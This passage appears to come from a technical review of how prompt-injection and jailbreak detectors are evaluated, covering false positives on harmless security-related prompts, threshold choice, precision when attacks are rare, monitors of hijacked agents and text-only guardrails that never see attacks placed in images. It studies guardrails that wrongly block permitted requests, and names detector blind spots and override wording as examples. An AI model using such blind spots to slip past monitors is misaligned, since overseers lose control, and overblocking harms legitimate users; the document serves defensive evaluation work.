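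Five further sets test particular weaknesses, such as disguised attacks or unfamiliar subjects. The hard benign set has 1,472 prompts. Shire and Kim took 872 from three public collections of instructions and conversations, filtering for subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour, regardless of whether any detector had flagged the prompts. The other 600 are curated prompts written under fixed guidelines, in eight equal groups that include security education, guardrail design, fiction and technical documentation.

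To check the labels, the first author reviewed 200 of the hard benign prompts and confirmed 197 as harmless. A second annotator, who could not see those labels, agreed on all but one. Errors at this rate could not explain the results. Even if 3% of the public prompts were really attacks and a detector flagged all of them, correcting the labels would lower a measured false-positive rate of 31.4% by only about two points.

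Shire and Kim trained three of the seven detectors: a simple model that gives a weight to each word and word pair, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. Two others, from ProtectAI and the DeBERTa-PI project, are ready-made injection detectors. The last two, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, have a broader purpose. The table shows all seven at their default threshold.

| Detector | F1 on the main test | False positives, public prompts | False positives, curated prompts |
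|---|---|---|---|
| Word-weight model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and detection rate D, or 2PD/(P + D), so it is high only when both are high. DeBERTa-v3 has an F1 of almost 0.99 but blocks nearly a third of the harmless prompts from public collections.

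The two results are compatible because the main test contains few prompts of the kind that mislead the detector. DeBERTa-v3 wrongly flagged about 23 of the test's 1,848 harmless prompts, too few to affect precision much. More than half of the prompts in the main test are attacks, a far larger share than in real traffic, which raises precision further. The F1 scores also favour the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, because the training data came from the same sources as the test.

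The detectors rank differently on public and curated prompts. ProtectAI has the lowest false-positive rate on the public prompts, but Llama Guard has the lowest on the curated ones, where ProtectAI flags 41.0%. An operator who used a benchmark with only one of these sources would misjudge at least one detector.

### What triggers the wrongful blocks

Harmless requests are wrongly blocked partly because they share vocabulary with attacks. In the word-weight model, the terms that count most towards an attack include "disregard", "guidelines", "system" and "tool". Words associated with overriding instructions appear in 22.7% of the harmless prompts from public collections. The model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking, so it would have blocked a user who was trying to prevent an attack. Shire and Kim also tried a list of fixed patterns. On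 the main test, it caught only 3.5% of attacks and flagged no harmless prompts, but it flagged 22.9% of the hard benign set.

A prompt's form also affects how often it is flagged. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that give the model a role, ask it to imagine a situation or tell it to run something, and 24.7% of the rest. Subjects other than security can also cause false flags. In a separate test, the word-weight model flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts and no harmless medical ones.

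The rate also varied among the three public collections. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 37.0% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. LMSYS-Chat-1M supplied 664 of the 872 prompts, so it largely determines the overall rate of 31.4%. If the three collections counted equally, the rate would be 20.0%.

Familiarity with the sources may explain some of these differences. The training data included other harmless prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS-Chat-1M. GPT-4o-mini had also rewritten every harmless prompt in the main collection, whereas the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts appear in their original wording. A detector trained on this data could have learned to associate GPT-4o-mini's style with harmlessness, which would make it more likely to flag ordinary human writing. Shire and Kim's experiments do not isolate this effect. The ready-made detectors were not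 trained on this data, and their results were mixed. ProtectAI flagged few of the public prompts, while DeBERTa-PI flagged most of them.

### Why a different threshold did not help

An operator who sees too many wrongful blocks can raise the threshold. Shire and Kim tested whether changing the threshold alone could give the three detectors they had trained an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. They trained each detector five times from different random starting points (seeds) and tried thresholds from 0 to 1.

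No detector, at any setting, reached a high enough F1 while keeping its false-positive rate within the 10% limit. Among the settings with a high enough F1, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3 and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% in every run of the word-weight model. The lowest rate in any single run was 12.3%, from DistilBERT. The 10% limit was lenient, and Shire and Kim note that many operators would tolerate fewer false positives.

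In one DeBERTa-v3 run, 32.1% of the hard benign prompts scored 0.9 or more, meaning the detector wrongly rated them as very likely attacks, while 62.8% scored 0.1 or less. Because few prompts scored in between, a small change in the threshold makes little difference to how many are blocked. Rescaling the scores into more accurate probabilities cannot help either, because it leaves the prompts in the same order.

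An operator can lower the false-positive rate by accepting more missed attacks. DistilBERT could meet the 10% limit on the whole hard benign set when Shire and Kim chose its threshold using those same prompts, which gives it an unfair advantage. At that threshold, it detected 78.9% of attacks.

The result does not hold for every detector. ProtectAI flagged only 8.3% of the public prompts at its default threshold, within the limit, but its F1 of 0.904 was too low to pass. Tuning the threshold to raise F1 brought it only to 0.93 and increased false positives on the hard benign set. A detector that flagged as few public prompts as ProtectAI but had better detection would pass.

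### Why more training examples helped only in part

Another common remedy is to add hard benign examples to the training data. Shire and Kim added 419 curated examples, none of which appeared in the test sets, and retrained the two small language models with five seeds each.

| False-positive rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, curated prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3, public prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% |
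| DistilBERT, curated prompts | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, public prompts | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Wrongful blocking of harmless requests almost disappeared on the curated prompts but barely changed on the public ones. DistilBERT's improvement on the public prompts was too inconsistent across the five seeds to count as established. The rate on the public prompts showed no clear trend with 100, 200, 300 or 419 added examples. F1 stayed the same on the main test but fell slightly on unfamiliar subjects, from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa-v3.

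A developer who tested only on curated prompts would wrongly conclude that wrongful blocks were no longer a problem. Results on the combined hard benign set would also be misleading, because DeBERTa-v3's overall rate of wrongful blocks fell from 38.3% to 18.4%, but almost all of that drop came from the curated prompts. A test of wrongful blocks therefore needs harmless prompts from a source that the developer did not use or imitate in training.

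Shire and Kim did not try adding training examples from public collections, which might work much better than curated ones. Their experiment therefore shows the limits of curated examples but does not settle whether training can fix the problem.

### From a stress test to a real product

PIDS-Bench is a stress test, and Shire and Kim warn that its rates do not predict how often a guardrail will block real users. That depends on how many of the users' requests resemble the hard ones. If s is the share of harmless requests that do, and DeBERTa-v3 behaves as it did in the benchmark, its false-positive rate would be

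(1 − s) × 1.2% + s × 31.4%.

For an airline where one request in a hundred touches on these subjects, the guardrail would wrongly block about 1.5% of harmless requests overall. For a service that teaches computer security, where the share might be half, it would block about 16%. The airline's low average doesn't show that the few customers who ask about these subjects would still have nearly a third of those questions blocked.

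This estimate covers only two kinds of request. The benchmark is entirely in English and contains only single-message conversations, so it cannot test whether guardrails block harmless follow-up questions. Both people who checked the labels were also members of the project.

### When a harmless request looks like a jailbreak

Most requests are easy to label as harmless or harmful. But researchers disagree about how to label a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper, such as a recipe request inside a script that tells the model to drop its rules.

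Waibl and colleagues label these prompts as harmless based on their intent, which is why Lakera Guard's false-positive rate in BELLS-O was so high. Wang and colleagues use a formal definition consistent with this approach, in which a jailbreak is a prompt that seeks a harmful response. Meta instead labels prompts by their form, and says Prompt Guard 2 should flag any explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". Under Meta's approach, blocking the wrapped recipe request is a correct detection.

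The same prompt can receive opposite labels. Datta and Rajasekar describe a prompt from WildGuardTest, a public test set, in which a user asks for help translating a historical novel for a class. The user assigns the model the role of a linguist and ends by telling it to override all previous requests. The dataset labels the prompt a jailbreak. Datta and Rajasekar call that a mistake because the purpose is academic, but the label looks right under Meta's definition because the user explicitly tries to replace earlier instructions.

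The choice of harmless requests can reverse the ranking of two guardrails. In an invented example, a test contains 100 harmful requests in jailbreak wrappers, 100 harmless requests in the same wrappers and 200 plain harmless requests. Guardrail A reacts mainly to the wrapper, and guardrail B mainly to the request inside it.

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful wrapped requests flagged (of 100) | 95 | 85 |
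| Harmless wrapped requests flagged (of 100) | 80 | 10 |
| Plain harmless requests flagged (of 200) | 2 | 2 |
| Detection rate, labelled by intent | 95% | 85% |
| False-positive rate, labelled by intent | 27.3% | 4.0% |
| Detection rate, labelled by form | 87.5% | 47.5% |
| False-positive rate, labelled by form | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Whether requests are labelled by intent or by form can change which guardrail looks better, even though neither guardrail's behaviour changes. When requests are labelled by intent, guardrail A wrongly blocks more than a quarter of the harmless ones, and most operators would choose guardrail B. But A looks excellent when they are labelled by form, while B seems to miss more than half of the attacks.

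The argument for labelling by form is that attackers can reuse wrappers. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) divides a jailbreak into a template and a payload, which is the harmful request an attacker inserts into the template. It also counts a template without a payload as a jailbreak if the template urges the model to comply with any request. Such a prompt is difficult to label by intent because it contains no harmful request. But if the guardrail lets it through, the user can send the harmful request in the next message. An attacker might also test a wrapper with a harmless question first.

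The argument for labelling prompts by intent is that ordinary users write in ways that resemble attacks. They give the model roles, set up fictional scenes and tell it to forget what they said before. Detectors often mistake these habits for attacks, as the results on role-play prompts in SelfGuard and role-giving prompts in PIDS-Bench show. If prompts were labelled by form instead, some of these errors would no longer count as false positives, although the users would still be blocked.

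The right rule depends largely on where the text comes from. Labelling by form makes more sense for web pages, documents and tool results, because they should not be a source of instructions for the assistant. The documentation for Meta's first detector, *Prompt Guard 86M*, gives the example of a website containing an instruction to recommend one product above all others. A rule based only on harmful content would allow this instruction because it is not dangerous in itself. The user would then get advice that a third party has manipulated.

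A detection rule meant for third-party data can be too broad for users' own messages. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had an "injection" label for commands that seem out of place or instructions directed at a language model, and its documentation recommended that label for third-party data. Almost everything a user types to a chatbot is an instruction to a language model. This probably explains why Prompt Guard flagged 97.8% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat when Datta and Rajasekar tested it, counting either of its attack labels as a detection. Meta later dropped the injection label as too broad to be useful.

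For a general chatbot, intent is usually the better rule, because blocking a harmless request denies the user an answer and prevents no harm. For an assistant with a narrow job, the operator may reasonably want the guardrail to block some harmless requests too. For example, if an airline forbids customers to change its assistant's role, a customer who tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and write a poem has broken that rule, even if the poem is harmless.

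A benchmark can serve both kinds of operator by giving each prompt two labels, one for whether it has a jailbreak wrapper and one for whether the request inside is harmful. The first three rows of the table are then enough to calculate the rates under either rule.

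## Thresholds, rare attacks and the final score

When a guardrail produces a score, its detection rate depends on the threshold, even if everyone agrees on the labels. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless requests. The table shows three thresholds for an invented guardrail that receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Missed attacks | Wrongful blocks |
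|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 5% | 20 | 49,950 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.05% | 200 | about 500 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids about 9,490 wrongful blocks but lets through 150 more attacks. Each row of the table is one point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. If a benchmark reports only one point, operators can't tell how the guardrail would perform at other thresholds.

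### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision follows from three numbers: the detection rate D, the false-positive rate F and the prevalence π, which is the share of requests that are attacks. Out of N requests, πN are attacks, and the guardrail flags DπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags F(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels and

precision = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

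At the 0.5 threshold, the guardrail correctly flags 950 attacks and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless requests, so its precision is 950/10,940, or 8.7%. A guardrail with the same 95% detection rate but a false-positive rate of 0.05% would wrongly flag about 500 requests, and its precision would be 66%. Catching all 1,000 attacks while keeping the false-positive rate at 1% would raise precision to only 9.1%.

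Precision is much higher on a typical benchmark. With 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, the guardrail with a 1% false-positive rate would make 950 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, for a precision of 99%. Shire and Kim calculate that DeBERTa-v3's precision falls similarly, from 89.3% when one in ten requests is an attack to 7.0% when one in a thousand is.

The formula also shows how low the false-positive rate, F, must be. With one attack per thousand requests and 95% detection, F must be about 0.095% for half of the flags to be correct, and about 0.011% for nine in ten. Small test sets can't verify such rates. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 independent harmless prompts with no wrongful blocks.

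Precision matters most when people review the flags, because it determines how much of their time goes to false alarms. When the guardrail blocks automatically, F alone determines how often a harmless user's requests fail. If F is 1%, one in a hundred fails, however many attackers there are.

### What the usual scores leave out

Accuracy is the share of requests that the guardrail handles correctly. In the invented traffic, 99.9% of requests are harmless, so a guardrail that never blocks anything is 99.9% accurate. At the 0.5 threshold, accuracy is 99.0%, so by this measure the guardrail is worse than having none.

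F1 gives no credit for passing harmless requests, so a guardrail that lets everything through can't score well. But F1 depends partly on precision, which changes with the share of requests that are attacks. On a test that is half attacks, F1 is 0.97 at both the 0.3 and 0.5 thresholds, with 0.5 slightly ahead, and 0.89 at 0.9. With one attack per thousand requests, it is 0.04 at 0.3, 0.16 at 0.5 and 0.70 at 0.9. A developer who picks the threshold with the best F1 on a balanced test would therefore choose 0.5, even though 0.9 would have the best F1 on real traffic.

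The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It doesn't depend on prevalence either, which makes it useful for comparing detectors across tests with different shares of attacks. But it gives as much weight to false-positive rates between 50% and 60%, which no operator would accept, as to those between 0% and 10%. A detector with a high AUROC can also still have a badly placed threshold.

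Many developers report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%. This makes comparisons fairer, because a guardrail can't score higher just by flagging more prompts. The result still depends on the test prompts. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set Prompt Guard 2's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a public collection. The guardrail then caught 46.8% of the attacks in that collection, compared with the 97.5% that Meta reports on its private benchmark. The collection has 399 harmless prompts, so four of them determined the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Two guardrails with the same detection rate at 1% false positives can also differ widely at 0.05%, a limit that a busy service may need.

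### The cost of each kind of error

To choose a threshold, an operator has to decide how bad a missed attack is compared with a wrongful block. If C_miss is the average harm of a missed attack and C_block that of a wrongful block, the expected cost per request is

π(1 − D) × C_miss + (1 − π)F × C_block.

In the invented traffic, the 0.5 threshold produces 50 misses and 9,990 wrongful blocks, while the 0.9 threshold produces 200 misses and about 500 wrongful blocks. The two thresholds do equal harm when one miss is as harmful as about 63 wrongful blocks. Of the three thresholds, 0.9 is best if a miss is less harmful than that, 0.3 is best if a miss is more harmful than about 1,330 wrongful blocks, and 0.5 is best in between. If attacks were ten times as common, the two boundaries would fall to about 6 and 132, because each step down in threshold would catch ten times as many additional attacks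 while adding almost the same number of wrongful blocks.

Low precision alone doesn't show that a threshold is too low. For example, an airline might decide that leaking one passenger's details is as bad as making 500 customers rephrase a question. It should then choose a threshold of 0.5, even though nine in ten of its blocks would be wrong.

If the score were the true probability p that a request is an attack, the operator could calculate the threshold directly. Passing the request would cost p × C_miss on average and blocking it would cost (1 − p) × C_block, so blocking would be cheaper whenever p exceeds C_block/(C_block + C_miss), which is about 0.2% for the airline. Few guardrails produce scores that can be used this way. A detector trained on data that is half attacks, for instance, will usually overestimate the probability of an attack in traffic where attacks are rare. So operators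 have to measure D and F at several thresholds and compare the costs.

A composite score also weights each kind of error, usually without stating the weights. Balanced accuracy, a common composite, averages the detection rate and the share of harmless requests that pass. It is 96.5% at the 0.3 threshold, 97.0% at 0.5 and 90.0% at 0.9. If one request in a thousand is an attack, averaging the two rates equally treats a miss as 999 times as harmful as a wrongful block, whereas plain accuracy treats them as equally harmful. Operators who would weight the errors differently need the two rates themselves, preferably at several thresholds.

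C_miss has to account for missed attacks that fail anyway. Biswas ran 210 injections against two small language models with no other defence, and 41% succeeded against one and 43% against the other. The attacks that ProtectAI's detector and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught, so there was no sign that the detectors missed mainly attacks that would have failed. For these models, the average miss would do about 0.4 times as much harm as a successful attack. The formula also treats requests as unrelated, which is wrong when an attacker keeps trying until an attack works.

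### Alerts about hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) applies the precision formula to detectors that look for agents redirected by planted instructions. The detectors read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session ends and send suspicious sessions to a human analyst. In eleven earlier evaluations that the paper reviews, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

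Abbasi and colleagues trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 synthetic sessions covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck with its own decision rule. This monitor, released by Meta, uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. The last column shows the results if 2% of sessions are attacks.

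| What the detector reads | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (such as session length) | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Actions, judged by AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Full text of the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |

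The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 still raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. For every 1,000 sessions, the analyst would receive 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be real. The detector's precision is about 80% on the test set, where half of the sessions are attacks, but it would be 0.4% if only 0.1% of sessions were attacks.

The full-text detector's high score reflects how AgentDrift was made. Each category of session came from its own template, and the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but 5% of the attacked ones. On recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, the same detector did no better than chance and flagged nothing at its original threshold.

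Ranking detectors by AUROC can also put them in the wrong order when attacks are rare. AlignmentCheck has a higher AUROC than the detector that reads only behaviour, but when Abbasi and colleagues averaged precision over all thresholds at 2% prevalence, it scored 0.089 and the behaviour detector scored 0.152. The behaviour detector is better at picking out a small number of highly suspicious sessions, which matters more when attacks are rare.

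The choice of harmless sessions also affected precision. The detector that reads behaviour and tool names flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. Its precision at 2% prevalence was therefore 11.7% with only ordinary sessions, 7.6% with the test's own mix (27% hard negatives) and 3.9% with only hard negatives. AlignmentCheck's precision varied even more between benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its language model, it flagged 31.3% of the harmless sessions in AgentDrift and 3.8% of those in AgentDojo, so its precision was 5.4% on AgentDrift and 32.0% on AgentDojo. AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions, so the precision there could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%.

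Nobody knows what share of real agent sessions is hijacked, so the 2% is an assumption. Most of the detectors are simple ones that Abbasi and colleagues built for the study, and a commercial product might do better. They advise reporting precision at stated prevalences and saying which harmless cases the figure includes, and that advice still applies to any detector.

### Missed attacks with scores near zero

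Lowering the threshold a little recovers only the missed attacks that scored just below it. Biswas measured how far below the threshold missed attacks score, using ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the public collection, which gave very low values of 0.028 for ProtectAI, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one. Biswas then tested other kinds of attack at the same thresholds.

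The attacks that got through had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Lowering the threshold from the usual default of 0.5 to 0.3 would catch hardly any of them.

Biswas summarises this with a "severity" measure, which is 1 minus the average score of the missed attacks. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case with enough misses to measure, largely because the thresholds are so low. With a threshold of 0.004, every missed attack scores below 0.004, so severity has to be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and points out that the misses score below the thresholds by a factor of two to thirty.

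Re-tuning the thresholds gives stronger evidence. Biswas tested 150 injections, placed in emails and tables, that tried to change how the assistant responds without adding harmful content. The results table shows the share of attacks missed at the original threshold and at a new threshold chosen to flag 1% of the harmless documents in the same test.

| Detector | AUROC | False positives, original threshold | Missed, original threshold | Missed, new threshold |
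|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |

Re-tuning made detection worse because the original thresholds flagged too many harmless documents, so the new ones had to be higher. No threshold can work well here, because attacks and harmless documents have similar scores. ProtectAI's AUROC is below 0.5, which means harmless documents tended to score higher than attacks. In a separate experiment, ProtectAI gave harmlessly worded injections an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document.

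A fourth detector failed for a different reason. Biswas prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, to judge whether a text contained an injection. It missed 80.5% of the same kind of attack at its original threshold, but its AUROC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. It usually ranked attacks above harmless documents, so a lower threshold should catch many more of them, though Biswas doesn't report how many.

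The miss rate alone would not separate these two problems. The Qwen judge needs a new threshold, and the other three need better training.

Overall calibration error, a common check on whether scores match real frequencies, can also miss this problem. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the inputs it scores at 0.3 are attacks. On another set of injections, which contained scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of only 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that scored every input at zero would have an overall error of only about 0.07.

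A second check that covers only uncertain cases also misses attacks that score near zero. The two-stage setup in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* passes prompts that score below 0.30 without further checks, so an attack that scores 0.005 would never reach the second stage.

All the documents in Biswas's injection tests came from one benchmark, BIPIA, and the injection was always at the end of the document. The results are therefore good evidence that these detectors can fail in ways that no choice of threshold would fix, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice.

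### Using a threshold on new text

Operators usually have to set a threshold before they have much traffic of their own. In *LLMail-Inject*, for example, Abdelnabi and colleagues used 300 synthetic emails and an existing test set to set their detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless texts. They later ran the detectors at the same settings on 1,000 real Enron emails, which are much longer and contain many ordinary requests to send or forward things.

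| Defence | False positives on Enron emails |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 5.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5.0% |
| Any of the four | 10.0% |

TaskTracker looks for changes in a language model's internal activations when the model reads an email. The thresholds transferred fairly well for the individual defences. With 1,000 emails, a rate of 5.7% is too close to the 5% limit to show that the limit was broken. The combination is more of a problem because an email counts as flagged if any one defence flags it. If the defences made unrelated mistakes, together they would flag about 14% of the emails. They actually flagged 10%, so some of their mistakes overlap, but this is still twice the limit for a single defence. An operator who combines guardrails needs to set the limit for the combination as a whole.

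Some of these false-positive rates were measured at different thresholds from the detection rates in the same paper. For the detection tests, Abdelnabi and colleagues raised the thresholds of the text classifier and TaskTracker to 0.99, at which neither flagged any of the synthetic emails. The text classifier then caught 60.4% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool. Pairing that figure with a false-positive rate from the Enron test would describe an operating point that nobody measured.

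The judge caught 99.4% of the first-phase attacks. It flagged none of the synthetic emails, but 5.0% of the Enron ones. If one email in a thousand were an attack and the judge flagged harmless emails at the Enron rate, only about 2% of the emails it flagged would be attacks.

Thresholds can transfer much worse than this. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on four of AgentDrift's five subject areas and tested them on the fifth, where all the tools were new. The detector that reads behaviour and tool names had false-positive rates of 50.3% to 72.2% across the areas, compared with 12.1% to 32.1% when it was trained on all five. Abbasi and colleagues then reset the threshold using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new area, so that the detector would raise alerts as often as before. This lowered the average false-positive rate to between 21.7% and 31.2%. But resetting a threshold this way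 only controls the number of alerts and can't improve the choice of sessions. After such a reset, the detector that reads the order of tool calls caught only 12.3% to 27.3% of attacks, assuming that 2% of sessions were attacks.

### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic. These guardrails are trained on data generated from a written constitution. An early prototype that prioritized blocking attacks refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

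In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds for a later version aimed at chemical weapons by maximizing the jailbreaks caught within three limits. The guardrail could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench. The total false-positive rate on single-turn WildChat queries could not exceed 5%. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the resulting system's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, a net increase of about 19 refusals.

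Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system. They measured it during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which the guardrail scores live traffic without acting on it. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the test's eight forbidden questions.

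| System | Refusal rate on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe of the model's activations, then a classifier | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

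The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% doesn't measure the benefit of the new design, because the 2025 figure counts added refusals per conversation and the 2026 figure counts the share of queries refused. The forbidden subjects, models and thresholds also differed. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design with separate input and output classifiers, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The newest system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. It had the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt, but only one was found, so the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the oldest design's measured rate of 0.019.

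Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the first three systems using a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and all three had lower refusal rates in production.

Neither the 0.38-point increase nor the 0.05% rate is a false-positive rate, because nobody had labelled the traffic. If a fraction π of requests are attacks, the guardrail's refusal rate is

R = πD + (1 − π)F,

which includes correct blocks as well as wrongful ones. One measured value of R fits many combinations of the other three numbers. In each of these invented cases, a guardrail refuses 500 out of a million requests, or 0.05%.

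| Attacks in a million requests | Detection rate | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 405 | 19% |
| 400 | 95% | 380 | 120 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 0 | 100% |

The last guardrail makes no wrongful blocks but misses half of the attacks. A refusal rate can therefore be low because the guardrail rarely blocks legitimate requests, because it misses attacks or because there are few attacks to block. When attacks are rare, the refusal rate is still useful as a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate, since wrongful blocks can't outnumber all blocks. The guardrail with 66% precision in the earlier example had a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but its refusal rate was 0.145% because it also blocked 950 attacks.

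Subtracting the unguarded model's refusals, as Sharma and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because some of the added refusals may be of attacks that the model would have answered. An average over all traffic can also hide a higher false-positive rate on the guarded subject. Sharma and colleagues note that false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions.

To find the false-positive rate, reviewers have to label a random sample of the refused requests. At 500 refusals per million requests, they could label all of them. The fraction of refusals that were correct is the precision, and the number of wrongful refusals divided by the number of harmless requests is the false-positive rate. Missed attacks are much harder to count because they are scattered among the 999,500 requests that passed.

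## Separating the guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals

In a test, the attacks are known in advance, so nobody has to search live traffic for attacks that were missed. But a failed attack doesn't show what stopped it. The guardrail may have blocked it, the model may have refused, or the model may have tried to comply and produced something useless. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish between these three kinds of failure.

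In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported attack success alongside the share of attacks that each guardrail let through, averaged over six types of jailbreak against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With Llama Guard checking the prompts, 9.2% of attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 10.0% that succeeded with no guardrail. Llama Guard let 70% of the attacks through, and most of those failed against the model itself. Most of the 30% that it blocked would have failed anyway. If it had blocked successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often within each type, attack success would have fallen by about 2.4 points instead of 0.8.

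### One guardrail, three results

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how much of a protected system's refusing the guardrail does. They put WildGuard, an open guardrail that reads only text, in front of two small models that accept both text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test cell (one combination of model, guardrail and type of attack) used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The guardrail's share of refusals is

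blocks / (blocks + refusals by the model).

| What the guardrail read | Blocks | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 91 and 36 | 0% | 7% and 59% |
| The disguised attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 25–48% |
| The plain request behind the disguised attack | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 1% |

In the image setting, the request appeared in plain words inside a picture, accompanied by fixed placeholder text. WildGuard received only the placeholder text. The first number in each pair is for InternVL3 and the second is for Pixtral.

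In the other two settings, the attacker disguised the request as a programming task or a logic problem and sent it as text. The model received the same disguised text in both settings, but the guardrail received that text in one and the original request from the benchmark's files in the other. A typical results table lists the guardrail, the model and the benchmark, so all three settings would look identical in it.

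The requests in the images were not disguised, so the 0% result isn't directly comparable with the other two. It is fairer to compare it with the result for the same plain requests sent as text, where WildGuard blocked all 100, a share of 100%.

Zhang and colleagues designed this analysis after collecting the data, which makes it easier to find a striking pattern by chance. So they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 more cells, where both held. An independent repeat of the two text settings gave almost the same counts.

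### A guardrail that never sees the attack

When the requests were in images, InternVL3 refused 91 of 100 with either WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 in front of it, and neither guardrail blocked any. With GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images as well as text, the system refused all 100, and the guardrail blocked 99 of them. InternVL3 refuses so many requests on its own that the totals of 91 and 100 hide most of the difference between the guardrails. Pixtral refuses fewer, and attacks on it succeeded 59% of the time with WildGuard, 61% with Llama Guard 3 and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

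The text guardrails blocked none of the attacks because the test software discarded the image before calling them. They also blocked none of the 200 harmless requests that Zhang and colleagues put into images. The zero block rate therefore doesn't show that they classify attacks poorly, and more training on text would not help. A guardrail that reads images closes this gap, but GuardReasoner-VL also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests in image form and 81 of 100 hard benign ones. It blocked similar numbers when the requests arrived as text.

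### What the harness lets a guardrail read

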